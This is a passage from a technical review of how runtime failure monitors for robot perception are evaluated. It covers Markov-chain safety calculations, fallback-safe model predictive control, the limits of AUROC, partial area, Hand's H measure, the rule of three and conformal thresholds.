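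The probability that the car goes from one position and speed to another is the sum of the matrix entries for the labels that would make the controller choose that move. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. Standard software can compute the probability that a whole run meets the requirement.

One of their matrices gives a pedestrian the right label with probability 10/15 (a recall of 67 percent per look), "object" with probability 2/15 and "nothing" with probability 3/15. A car that starts at speed 10 has just enough room to stop, so it must slow down at every step. Either "pedestrian" or "object" is good enough for the first nine steps, but the tenth label has to be "pedestrian". The chance of stopping correctly is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9 percent (the paper misprints 0.0895 as 0.895). The chance is higher for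 cars that start slower, because they have more opportunities to recover from a wrong label.

Badithela and colleagues then varied precision and recall. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when it didn't need to, so maximizing recall could not satisfy all the requirements.

AUROC can't replace the matrix in this calculation because the chain requires the probability of each label at the robot's threshold, and AUROC doesn't determine any of those probabilities. A and B have the same AUROC but would produce very different chains. To include a failure predictor, one could add "alarm" to the list of labels, with the fallback as the controller's response.

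The chain draws a new label at every step, independently of the last, and this is the method's weak point. If the first label persisted instead, the fast car would stop correctly with a probability of 10/15, or 67 percent, rather than 9 percent. Assuming independence makes the car look worse here, because success requires ten acceptable labels in a row, but it made the car look safer in the stopped-car example, where a crash required 14 misses in a row. A designer who doesn't know how errors cluster can't tell in advance whether the method will overestimate or underestimate safety. The method also covers only scenes in which nothing but the car moves.

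### Keeping a safe plan available

All of these calculations take the fallback as given. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) considers what happens when the robot has moved somewhere its fallback no longer works. If a delivery drone's fallback is to land, an alarm raised while it is over a busy road comes too late, however quickly the monitor reacts to the failure.

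Their solution changes how the robot behaves before any alarm. They first define a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe without its perception system, such as standing on the ground away from the road. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the first step. At every step, it makes two plans:

- The normal plan pursues the mission and uses the perception system.
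- The fallback plan reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only measurements that stay reliable, such as speed.

Both plans must begin with the same command. If the monitor raises an alarm after that command, the rest of the fallback plan is still available. The controller takes a step only if it can find such a pair of plans.

In a simulation, a drone had to cross an unsafe strip of ground. With this method, it kept a landing spot on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only when it had a plan for landing on the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback only after its vision failed came down in the unsafe strip.

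The method reduces *q* in the harm equation to zero as long as wind and other disturbances stay within known limits, the fallback's measurements are accurate, and the monitor detects the failure as soon as the perception error exceeds its permitted size. It also makes driving slower and more cautious even when there are no alarms, so counting false alarms alone would understate the system's drawbacks.

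Sinha and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to taxi along a runway. They had trained its network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but snow, rain or darkness could now set in during a run. When the monitor raised an alarm, the aircraft braked to a stop. They used 100 runs to set the alarm threshold and 900 to test it. The share of perception failures that the monitor missed stayed within the chosen limit, and there were almost no false alarms even when that limit was 5 percent. With a limit of 10 percent, the aircraft never left its permitted strip. In more than 80 percent of the runs that the monitor stopped, the aircraft would have left the strip without the alarm.

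That is a strong result for 100 calibration runs, but 5 percent is 500 times the delivery robot's limit of 1 in 10,000. Meeting that limit would take about 10,000 calibration runs with failures, a problem that a later section discusses.

### Better perception can leave a worse monitor

In the harm equation, *f* and *m* may not be independent, so a designer cannot always improve them separately. Halving the number of perception failures halves the harm from missed failures only if the monitor catches the same share of the remaining failures as it did before.

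Suppose engineers retrain the delivery robot's perception system, and it stops making 150 of the 180 errors that predictor A can detect but still makes the same errors at glass doors. The last row of the table shows a worse case, in which retraining removes 170 of the detectable errors but also makes the network confidently wrong in ten new situations.

| Perception system | Failures in 10,000 | Caught by A | Missed by A | Missed-failure rate | A's AUROC |
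|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 180 | 20 | 10% | 0.90 |
| Retrained | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Retrained, more confident | 40 | 10 | 30 | 75% | 0.25 |

In the middle row, perception fails a quarter as often, but the robot is no safer, though it makes fewer emergency stops. In the last row, the robot misses 50 percent more failures even though perception accuracy has risen from 98 to 99.6 percent. A designer who multiplied the new failure rate by the old missed-failure rate would have expected four misses instead of 30.

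Engineers first met this difficulty in conventional software. Guerin and colleagues trace the idea of checker coverage, or how well a checking program protects a main program, to work by Popov and Strigini in 2010. As the table shows, coverage depends on both programs. Guerin and colleagues likewise warn that a monitor's results hold only for the perception model and conditions used in the test, so testers need to measure *m* again after every update to the perception system.

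The dependence can also appear without retraining, when conditions get worse for both systems at once. In the runway study, the monitor that reads the network's activity caught 20 percent of the errors on normal images. As Dario and colleagues added more noise, the network's error rate rose from 20 to 82 percent, while the monitor's recall fell to 6 percent. When they changed the brightness instead, recall rose to 34 percent as errors became more common. Averaging the missed-failure rate over both conditions would hide how many errors the monitor misses under heavy noise.

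A monitor with a different source of information is less likely to share the network's blind spots. Burton suggests using radar to look for objects that a camera has missed. For the delivery robot, an ultrasonic sensor would detect many glass doors, because glass reflects sound even when it looks like open space.

### Alarms change what the robot meets next

Most of the tests in earlier sections used recordings or fixed sets of images, so they measured *m* and *a* on scenes that the robot reached without its monitor. Once the monitor can stop the robot, the robot reaches different scenes. For example, a robot that brakes on a crowded pavement may attract curious people, who block its view and cause new perception failures.

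The harm equation can include this effect if *f* depends on *a*. Suppose one needless stop in 1,000 causes another dangerous failure. With one false alarm an hour, *f* rises only from 0.01 to 0.011. With 72 an hour, it rises to 0.082, and the monitor must then miss no more than about one dangerous failure in 82,000. Alarms can also lower *f*, for instance if slowing down gives the robot sharper images.

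Sinha and colleagues account for the change by adding a term to their limit on missed failures. The term measures how much the first perception failure in a real run differs statistically from the first failure in a calibration run. It could be large if the robot used another controller during calibration, and there is no general way to calculate it. They remove the term by collecting the calibration runs with the same controller, in the same mix of conditions, and with a supervisor that knows the aircraft's true position and triggers the fallback at the first failure.

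Their aircraft also never returns to normal control after an alarm, so nobody has to predict what it would meet next. A delivery robot that stopped at its first alarm and waited for collection would be easier to analyse for the same reason, but it would make few deliveries. If a robot carries on after an alarm, testers have to let the alarms take effect and count what follows. Ferreira and colleagues cite experiments in which simulated driving exposed safety violations that offline tests had missed. Repeating runs with the monitor switched off, as Farid and colleagues did with their drone, can also reveal accidents that the alarms caused.

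## Whether ranking metrics say anything about missed failures and false alarms

The harm equation depends on how often a monitor misses failures and raises false alarms at the threshold the robot uses. Most papers on failure prediction report AUROC first, which gives neither rate. The argument against using AUROC to measure safety has four steps.

1. A deployed monitor runs at one operating point.
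2. Safety limits both error rates at that point.
3. AUROC averages over all operating points.
4. A monitor with an equal or higher AUROC may therefore be less safe.

The argument also applies to AUGRC when the perception system stays the same, because AUROC then determines which predictor has the better AUGRC.

### How well the premises hold

Only part of the curve is relevant, because a robot that brakes at half of its correct outputs is useless. This holds even for monitors with more than one operating point, which might slow a robot at one threshold and stop it at a higher one. It also holds when the operating point drifts as conditions change, as it did for Lee and Har's robot arms.

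More than one pair of error rates can meet the safety limit. The harm equation adds the harm from misses to the harm from false alarms, so a robot can have more of one if it has less of the other. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, draws this kind of limit as a sloping line across the ROC graph, with the acceptable operating points above it. The robot needs a separate limit on needless stops so that it can finish its work. Both limits apply at the operating point, regardless of the rest of the curve.

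AUROC equals the average recall over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100 percent, weighted equally. Rates below 1 percent therefore get 1 percent of the weight, and rates above 50 percent get half. If a predictor's recall fell from 100 percent to zero at every false-alarm rate below 1 percent, its AUROC would drop by only 0.01.

The conclusion follows, and predictors A and B are an example. The exception is when one predictor's ROC curve is above another's everywhere, which gives it the higher recall at every false-alarm rate and the higher AUROC. But Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, expects curves to cross in most practical comparisons, because researchers usually compare classifiers that perform about equally well. He cites a 1998 study in which only one of ten datasets had a single classifier that was best at every threshold.

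Still, "may be less safe" is a weak conclusion, because it leaves open how far AUROC restricts the error rates and how often the monitor with the higher AUROC is the worse one.

### What an AUROC implies about one operating point

If a predictor has a false-alarm rate *x* and a missed-failure rate *m* at its threshold, its ROC curve passes through the point (*x*, 1 − *m*). The curve never falls from left to right, so its height is at most 1 − *m* to the left of that point and at least 1 − *m* to the right.

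- To the left of the point, the curve is no higher than 1 − *m*. A rectangle *x* wide and *m* high in the top left corner is therefore above the curve, so 1 − AUROC is at least *xm*.
- To the right of the point, the curve is no lower than 1 − *m*. A rectangle 1 − *x* wide and 1 − *m* high is therefore below the curve, so AUROC is at least (1 − *x*)(1 − *m*).

Solving both for *m* gives

1 − AUROC ÷ (1 − *x*) ≤ *m* ≤ (1 − AUROC) ÷ *x*.

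Sameni states the same limits in terms of sensitivity and specificity. Stein's *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* uses similar limits in the other direction, to work out the possible AUROC of a Covid-19 test or a fraud detector when its makers report results at only one threshold.

Suppose a designer wants to miss at most 1 percent of failures at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The predictor must have an AUROC of at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, but only an AUROC of 0.9999 or more guarantees that it meets the target. Between those values, AUROC doesn't determine whether a predictor meets the target. For the delivery robot's limit of one missed failure in 10,000, at the same false-alarm rate, the two values are 0.9899 and 0.999999.

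Tighter limits would require more information about the curve. At an AUROC of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the limits allow any missed-failure rate from 0 to 100 percent. B's curve reaches both extremes because it rises vertically at that false-alarm rate.

The limits also show how much higher one predictor's AUROC must be to guarantee that it misses fewer failures than another. At 1 percent false alarms, a predictor with an AUROC of 0.90 misses at least 9.1 percent of failures, so a second predictor needs an AUROC above 0.9991 to be certain of missing fewer.

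### Tighter limits for concave curves

Many ROC curves are roughly concave, meaning they get steadily flatter from left to right. Zhang and Mueller (2005) prove in *A Note on ROC Analysis and Non-Parametric Estimate of Sensitivity* that the slope changes in only one direction if the score is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is for a failure than for a non-failure.

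A concave curve can't go below the straight lines that join the operating point to the two ends of the graph. The area under those lines is 1 − (*x* + *m*) ÷ 2, so

*m* ≥ 2(1 − AUROC) − *x*.

The curve also can't go above a straight line that touches it at the operating point. Any such line cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the graph, and the smallest possible triangle has an area of 2*xm*. Hence

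*m* ≤ (1 − AUROC) ÷ 2*x*,

as long as neither error rate is above 50 percent. If *m* is above 50 percent, the upper limit is 1 − *x* ÷ (2(1 − AUROC)).

The table gives the possible missed-failure rates at 1 percent false alarms.

| AUROC | Any curve | Concave curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 29–100% | 59–98% |
| 0.90 | 9–100% | 19–95% |
| 0.99 | 0–100% | 1–50% |
| 0.999 | 0–10% | 0–5% |
| 0.9999 | 0–1% | 0–0.5% |

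To meet the target of 1 percent on both errors, a predictor needs an AUROC of at least 0.99 if its ROC curve is concave, compared with 0.9801 if concavity isn't assumed. The AUROC that guarantees the target falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9998. Assuming concavity therefore helps a designer reject predictors but hardly helps in approving them.

Assuming concavity isn't safe either. *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) notes that the measured curves of machine-learning classifiers quite often fall below the diagonal near one end, which a concave ROC curve can't do. A's curve does this at the right end and B's at the left. A designer who needs very high recall or very few false alarms has to look at those ends.

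ROC curves with ordinary shapes can also differ a lot at the same AUROC. If the scores of failures and non-failures each follow a normal distribution, spaced to give an AUROC of 0.90, the error rates still depend on how widely the failure scores spread compared with the non-failure scores.

| Spread of failure scores, relative to non-failures | Missed at 1% false alarms | False alarms at 95% recall |
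|---|---|---|
| One third | 99.8% | 21% |
| Equal | 70% | 43% |
| Three times | 28% | 81% |

The predictor in the bottom row is the best of the three when false alarms must be rare and the worst when misses must be rare. With equal spreads, a predictor needs an AUROC of about 0.9995 for its miss rate and false alarm rate to both be 1 percent.

### A low AUROC can rule a monitor out

The lower limits on the false-alarm rate are more useful than the upper ones. Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor for missed road users had an AUROC of 0.704. To catch 95 percent of the failures, any predictor with that AUROC must raise false alarms on at least 1 − 0.704 ÷ 0.95 = 26 percent of the good scans. If its ROC curve is concave, the minimum is 54 percent. The bell-curve model with equal spreads predicts 81 percent, and the monitor's measured rate was 76 percent.

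AUROC alone is therefore enough to show that this monitor can't be used to trigger emergency braking at 95 percent recall, since even a false alarm rate of 26 percent would be far too high. Adjusting the threshold wouldn't change that. A designer can apply this test to a published AUROC without access to the monitor's scores. A monitor that fails the test needs a better ranking, although passing doesn't remove the need to test it at its operating point.

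### A higher AUROC with more missed failures

Keser and Knoll's results for the object detector DETR on KITTI, a set of urban driving images, look like a real case where the less safe monitor had the higher AUROC. Their monitor, LFA, combines information from several of the detector's layers. It had a higher AUROC than LFR, an older method that uses only the last layer, but missed more than three times as many failures.

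The thresholds weren't matched, so LFR may have missed fewer failures simply because its threshold produced more alarms. Keser and Knoll don't report false-alarm rates, but they do report F1 scores. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so F1 and recall together give the precision, and from that the number of false alarms. The table assumes that F1 treats images with errors as the positive class. It also includes Keser and Knoll's results for a second detector, Faster R-CNN.

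| Detector and monitor | AUROC | Missed, per 100 failures | False alarms, per 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, LFA | 0.912 | 21.0 | 1.3 |
| DETR, LFR | 0.891 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, LFA | 0.842 | 19.9 | 49 |
| Faster R-CNN, LFR | 0.793 | 19.9 | 67 |

The objection is right about DETR. LFR raised nearly three times as many false alarms as LFA, so the two monitors were at different operating points. We can't tell from the published numbers whether LFA would miss more or fewer failures than LFR if its threshold were lowered until it raised as many false alarms. At the thresholds used, though, LFR is clearly the better choice for safety, because it catches 15 more failures for about two extra false alarms.

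With Faster R-CNN, the two monitors happened to miss the same share of failures, so their false alarms can be compared directly. The monitor with the higher AUROC raised about a quarter fewer.

Judging by the figures Keser and Knoll report, DETR seems to have made errors on most of the test images. By the limits above, LFR's AUROC and recall mean that it raised false alarms on at least 5 percent of the error-free images. Yet it raised only 3.6 false alarms per 100 images with errors. Both can be true only if at least 59 percent of the test images contained an error. This conflicts with Keser and Knoll's explanation of the DETR result, which is that DETR makes few errors and so leaves a very unbalanced test set.

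Yatbaz and colleagues had a similar result and interpreted it more carefully. At a failure-probability threshold of 0.5, their monitor missed 34 percent of failures, while a version that used only the latest scan missed 26 percent despite its lower AUROC. But the single-scan version raised false alarms on 47 percent of good scans, compared with 37 percent for the full monitor. They concluded that the two monitors were at different points on their ROC curves. When both were set to 95 percent recall, the full monitor, which had the higher AUROC, raised fewer false alarms.

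### Mammograms that nobody needs to read

A breast cancer screening study is a better test because it set every model's threshold by the same recall targets. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find mammograms that radiologists could safely leave unread. Dismissing a case with cancer corresponds to a missed failure, and sending a healthy case to the radiologist corresponds to a false alarm.

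They compared five ways of training the last layer of the same network. The baseline used log loss alone. One version added the Brier score, and another added focal loss, which puts less weight on easy examples. The other two included focal loss and a penalty for any cancer whose score was near or below the dismissal threshold. One of these kept the threshold fixed during training, and the other recalculated it every round.

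The team set each model's final threshold on a fifth of the cases and tested it on the rest. In the larger of their two datasets, the test part had 9,530 cases, 389 of them with cancer.

| Training | AUROC | Dismissed, 98% recall target | Dismissed, 95% recall target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.722 | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| With Brier score | 0.722 | 9.0% | 13.4% |
| With focal loss | 0.727 | 7.5% | 17.8% |
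| With penalty, fixed threshold | 0.728 | 9.9% | 17.1% |
| With penalty, recalculated threshold | 0.714 | 14.3% | 19.7% |

The model with the lowest AUROC dismissed the most cases at both targets without missing more cancers. The paper's confidence limits imply that it missed six cancers at the 98 percent target, while each of the other models missed seven.

AUROC was no help here because it only loosely limits how many healthy cases a model can dismiss at 98 percent recall. An AUROC of 0.714 allows anywhere from none to 73 percent, and an AUROC of 0.728 raises the maximum to 74 percent. The penalty acted mainly on the lowest-scoring cancers, and changing the scores of a few of those hardly affects AUROC, which averages over all thresholds.

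This doesn't make a low AUROC a good sign, because the order of the five AUROCs is uncertain. With 389 cancers, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.015, roughly the gap between the highest and lowest values in the table, although comparisons on the same cases are more precise than that. On the smaller dataset, the same training method had the highest AUROC and also dismissed the most. It is safer to conclude that the five models had nearly equal AUROCs but differed by a factor of two in the quantity that mattered.

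### The case for AUROC during development

Researchers often don't know the operating point when they develop a method. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) observes that it may not be possible to choose the threshold until the classifier is applied, because the choice depends on how serious each kind of error is. The same failure predictor might need one threshold in a car that brakes at each alarm and another in a delivery robot that calls an operator. For this reason, Traub and colleagues reserve fixed thresholds for judging applications. They think recall at one chosen false-alarm rate can be highly misleading about a classifier's general ability.

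A single arbitrary operating point is a poor basis for choosing a method, since the bell-curve predictors above rank differently at 1 percent false alarms than at 95 percent recall. But a designer who doesn't know the exact operating point usually knows roughly where it will be. No robot will run with false-alarm rates of 50 percent or more, yet those rates make up half the range AUROC averages over.

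AUROC is also steadier, because every failure contributes to it. An operating point can depend on very few cases, as the mammography thresholds did. In the larger dataset, the part used for setting thresholds had 97 cancers, so a 98 percent target allowed one miss, and the second-lowest cancer score set the threshold. The corresponding part of the smaller dataset had 30 cancers, so the target allowed no misses, and the lowest-scoring cancer set the threshold.

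Suppose the bell-curve model holds with equal spreads, AUROC is 0.90, and the test set has 200 failures and a much larger number of non-failures. The standard error is then about 0.011 for AUROC and about 6 percentage points for the false-alarm rate at 95 percent recall. An improvement that raises AUROC by 0.012 lowers that false-alarm rate by about 4 points. The AUROC change is slightly larger than its standard error but the false-alarm change is smaller than its own, so detecting the improvement equally well from the false-alarm rate would take about three times as many failures.

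That is a real advantage when each failure takes hours of driving to find, but it depends on the improvement raising all the failure scores by about the same amount. The training penalty in the mammography study didn't do that, and AUROC didn't reflect its benefit.

In Yatbaz and colleagues' experiments, AUROC was only slightly steadier than the false-alarm rate at 95 percent recall. Using earlier scans raised AUROC by 0.018, six times its standard deviation over three training runs, and lowered the false-alarm rate by 5.9 percentage points, about four and a half times its standard deviation. The improvement showed in both measures, but these standard deviations reflect only the variation between training runs, not the chance selection of test scans.

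### Partial area as a compromise

A researcher who knows the rough operating range can average over that range alone, which gives a partial area under the ROC curve. Hand notes that McClish proposed such a measure in 1989 and that Dodd and Pepe developed another version in 2003. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004), a guide for radiologists, presents the partial area alongside the full area and sensitivity at one false-positive rate.

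Partial area under the ROC curve gives a much stronger guarantee than the full area, AUROC. Recall never falls as the false-alarm rate rises, so recall at the end of a range is at least as high as the average over that range. If a predictor's average recall is 99 percent over false-alarm rates from 0 to 1 percent, it misses at most 1 percent of failures at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. AUROC guarantees this only when it is at least 0.9999.

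A predictor can meet the same target with a poor partial area. If its recall jumps from zero to 99 percent when the false-alarm rate reaches 0.9 percent, its average recall over the range is only 10 percent. A poor partial area is therefore not enough reason to reject a predictor that will operate at the end of the range.

The range can restrict either error rate, and the choice determines whether A or B scores better. Over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10 percent, A has an average recall of 90 percent and B has zero. Over recalls from 90 to 100 percent, A raises an alarm on every correct output and B on only 10 percent of them. A designer who must limit needless stops should restrict the false-alarm rate, and one who must limit misses should restrict recall. Researchers should choose the range before they see the results, because it would be easy to report only the more flattering one.

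Partial area over a narrow range also loses much of AUROC's stability because it depends on few outputs. For the delivery robot, false-alarm rates up to 1 percent involve only the 98 highest-scoring of 9,800 correct outputs, and recalls above 95 percent involve only the 10 lowest-scoring of 200 failures. Partial area is most useful when the range is wide enough to include a fair number of failures but excludes thresholds at which the robot could not work.

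### Hand's objection to AUROC

Hand's main objection is not that curves cross. He argues that AUROC applies a different standard to each classifier. For any given ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, some threshold minimises the total cost. A designer who doesn't know the ratio could average this minimum over a range of plausible ratios. Hand proves that AUROC is equivalent to such an average, but that the weight on each ratio comes from the classifier's own scores. (For curves that are not concave, this holds for the area after straight lines have bridged the dips.)

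The calibrated versions of A and B, which both have an AUROC of 0.95, make this concrete.

- For A, 98 percent of the weight is on a single ratio, at which a miss costs 490 times as much as a false alarm. The rest is on the extreme case where misses cost nothing.
- For B, 12 percent of the weight is on a ratio of 4.9. The other 88 percent is on the extreme case where false alarms cost nothing.

The average costs are equal, but they are based on different assumptions about how bad a miss is, which makes no sense because hitting a glass door does the same harm whichever predictor the robot carries. If a miss is given the same weight for both predictors, the tie generally disappears, and which one is better depends on the weight. If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, A's 20 misses are equivalent to 200 false alarms, so A is better than B, which has 980. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms,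 A's misses are equivalent to 2,000, so B is better.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. His default weights are symmetrical and highest where the two errors are equally serious. They suit robots badly, because cases where a miss is at least 100 times as serious as a false alarm get only about 0.03 percent of the weight. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* revised the default, but Hand advises researchers to use weights that fit their problem if they have them, and to report the standard version as well.

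Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem comes from assuming that users always choose the best threshold. They consider this too optimistic, because the best threshold on validation data may not be the best one later. They instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case, whatever the costs. If every balance between the two errors is equally likely, the expected loss is

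(1 − AUROC) ÷ 2 + ¼.

The weights no longer depend on the classifier, so AUROC is a coherent measure of expected loss. Flach and colleagues also point out that Hand never disputed that AUROC is the probability of ranking a random pair correctly. They add that the H measure is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and that its default weights are no less arbitrary than equal weights.

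The reply answers the charge of incoherence by assuming that the threshold is chosen at random. Under that assumption, even a perfect predictor has an expected loss of ¼, because a random threshold often misclassifies situations that the predictor has ranked correctly. A delivery robot with its threshold set this way would brake in about half of all situations on average. Designers sometimes set thresholds badly, but they still give some thought to the harm involved, so the result gives a roboticist little reason to use AUROC as a measure of safety.

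Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, argue that the incoherence doesn't depend on costs. If every classifier's scores are true probabilities, averaging accuracy over thresholds drawn from a classifier's own scores means treating a threshold of 0.9 as likely for one classifier and unlikely for another. They think beliefs about the threshold should come from the problem.

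They accept AUROC as coherent only when the user will flag a fixed share of all cases but doesn't yet know what share. Even then, AUROC treats every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which they think is seldom if ever appropriate. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) defend AUROC but give similar practical advice. They recommend comparing expected losses under the threshold-choice method that fits what the user knows about the application.

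A fleet of delivery robots with a fixed number of remote operators is close to the case Hand and Anagnostopoulos describe, except that the fleet's owner knows the share of situations that can be flagged. If the operators can handle 200 alarms in every 10,000 situations, A catches 180 failures and B catches none. If they can handle 1,180, A still catches 180 and B catches all 200.

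## Showing a low missed-failure rate from limited data

Predictor B caught all 200 failures in its test, but it could still miss some in use. A predictor that misses 1 percent of failures has a 13 percent chance of catching 200 in a row. The delivery robot's monitor must miss no more than 1 in 10,000 dangerous failures, and showing that a monitor meets that limit requires a test with far more than 200 failures.

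### The rule of three

If failures are independent and a monitor misses a share *m* of them, its chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no misses can reject every value of *m* for which this chance is below 5 percent. The largest value that remains is the 95 percent upper limit,

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

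| Failures, all caught | 95% upper limit on the missed-failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The top two rows apply to the drone flights of Farid and colleagues, whose predictors missed none of the 2 failures on the ordinary course and none of the 9 on the course with hidden obstacles. Even the result from 9 failures is consistent with a predictor that misses a quarter of all crashes.

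When a monitor has missed some failures, the exact binomial upper limit is the value of *m* at which there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing that many misses or fewer. Predictor A missed 20 of 200 failures, so its limit is about 14 percent. Showing a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failures if the monitor misses none, 47,000 if it misses one, and 78,000 if it misses three. To have a good chance of passing, a monitor's true rate must be well below the allowed rate. A monitor that misses 1 failure in 20,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 percent chance of catching all 30,000 failures.

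The delivery robot has one dangerous failure per 100 hours, so observing 30,000 failures would take 3 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each drive 10 hours a day would need 300 days.

Better perception doesn't shorten this test. If dangerous failures become ten times rarer, the monitor can miss ten times as large a share of them and still meet the target, so 3,000 failures are enough, but each takes ten times as long to find. The total stays at 3 million hours because, by the same rule of three, it depends only on the target of one harmful event per million hours. Testing the monitor on naturally occurring failures therefore takes as long as driving the whole robot and waiting for harm. The only way to save time is to produce failures faster, in simulation or by staging them, and those failures may differ from real ones.

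### Why frames don't count as separate failures

Suppose B's 200 failures are camera frames from 10 encounters with glass doors, 20 from each. If B catches either every frame of an encounter or none, the test has only 10 independent results, and the upper limit on the missed-failure rate is 26 percent instead of 1.5 percent.

Correlation is usually less extreme than that. A common approximation for the number of independent failures that *n* frames are worth is

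*n* ÷ (1 + (*g* − 1) × *c*),

where *g* is the number of frames per encounter and *c* is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same encounter. With a correlation of 0.5, the 200 frames are worth about 19 independent failures, and the limit is about 15 percent.

Encounters can be correlated too. If all 10 were with the same door, the test provides very little evidence about other doors. The same is true of failures that all occurred on one street or in one snowstorm.

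Sinha and colleagues avoided correlation within runs by using only one score from each calibration run of their taxiing aircraft, the score at the first perception failure, when the monitor has to react. This simplifies the statistics, but it assumes that the runs are independent of each other, and a run with hundreds of failing frames contributes only one data point.

### Conformal thresholds

So far, the monitor's threshold has been fixed before the test. Conformal prediction can instead set it from the failures themselves. It is a family of methods that use ranks among past cases to give a guarantee about a new one. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied it to missed failures in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. Leaving aside how they treat ties, the method has four steps.

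1. Collect *n* failures that played no part in training the monitor, and score each one.
2. Choose the missed-failure rate *e* to allow, and calculate *k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *e*), rounded up.
3. Set the threshold at the *k*-th highest of the *n* scores.
4. Raise an alarm whenever a new score reaches the threshold.

With 99 failures and a limit of 5 percent, *k* is 95, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest failure score. A new failure's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, and the monitor misses the failure only if its score is one of the lowest five.

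If *k* is larger than *n*, no failure score is low enough to serve as the threshold, and the monitor must always raise an alarm. The method therefore needs at least 1 ÷ *e* − 1 failures, which is 19 for a limit of 5 percent and 9,999 for a limit of 1 in 10,000. Luo and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on the order of the scores can do much better. With 200 failures, any such rule that guarantees a missed-failure rate of 1 in 10,000 must raise false alarms in at least 98 percent of safe situations.

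Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded drives, using a network that forecasts where other road users will go. They counted it as a failure when another road user came too close, and they based the score on the predicted distance. They usually had about 50 dangerous examples for calibration. In their tests, the missed-failure rate stayed within the limit, and the false-alarm rate was below 1 percent in many settings.

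The guarantee holds for any score, so the low false-alarm rates come from the quality of the forecasts. Predictor A would meet a 5 percent limit only by stopping the robot in nearly every situation.

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, used even less data. A person watches a drone's flights and stops each one that becomes unsafe. A monitor stores the drone's state at each stop and later raises an alarm when the drone comes close to a stored state. With 25 unsafe flights, the lowest missed-failure rate the monitor can enforce is 1 in 26, or 3.8 percent. In one simulation, 52 percent of flights crashed without the monitor, so at a 3.8 percent missed-failure rate, at most 2 percent of all flights should crash without a warning.

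Feldman and colleagues' guarantee covers a whole flight, although it is derived from one state per flight. If a flight becomes unsafe without any alarm, there was no alarm in its last state, and the probability of that is at most *e*. But an alarm in the last state counts as a catch even if it comes too late to prevent a crash. They suggest labelling a state from several steps earlier as unsafe, so that the guarantee would account for the time the fallback needs to stop.

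### An average guarantee and a confident one

Luo and colleagues point out that catching 30 failures out of 30 cannot prove a missed-failure rate below 5 percent, since the upper confidence limit is 9.5 percent. Their conformal method still guarantees a rate of at most 5 percent from 30 failures because the guarantee applies to the average over all the sets of failures that a designer might have collected. Some sets give a threshold that misses more than 5 percent of failures, and others give one that misses fewer.

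For independent failures and a threshold at the lowest of their scores, the chance of an unlucky set is (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

| Calibration failures | Average missed-failure rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5.0% | 38% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 21% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5% |

Farid and colleagues make the same criticism. In their small mathematical model, conformal rules met a 5 percent limit on average, but many individual rules exceeded it.

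The difference matters most to fleet owners. Luo and colleagues argue that the average is good enough for a single driver, who will rarely face more than one dangerous failure, but less reassuring for a company, because misses can be correlated. Correlation alone would cluster the misses without making them more frequent. A worse problem is that all the robots share a threshold, so if the calibration set was unlucky, they all miss too many failures.

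The remedy is to collect more failures. Luo and colleagues estimate that a high-confidence guarantee takes on the order of 1 ÷ *e*² failures, where *e* is the limit on the missed-failure rate. Their formula gives about 600 for a limit of 5 percent at 95 percent confidence, but 59 are enough if the threshold is set at the lowest failure score. At that threshold, requiring 95 percent confidence takes about three times as many failures as not requiring it. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 failures instead of 10,000.

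### Thresholds set on successes alone

Many recent monitors for robot arms use no failures for calibration. Their designers apply the same procedure to successful runs and set the threshold above most of those runs' scores. This limits the false-alarm rate but not the missed-failure rate, because the procedure doesn't use scores from failed runs. Predictor B, for instance, would meet a 5 percent false-alarm limit and miss every failure.

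In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present a monitor that raises an alarm when the camera images look unfamiliar and the robot's planned movements are also unusually uncertain. They calibrated it on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. They state that their guarantee is about recognising successes, and that a similar guarantee for failures would need failure data. The table shows their results for three kinds of threshold, averaged over five tasks and over false-alarm limits from 1 to 10 percent.

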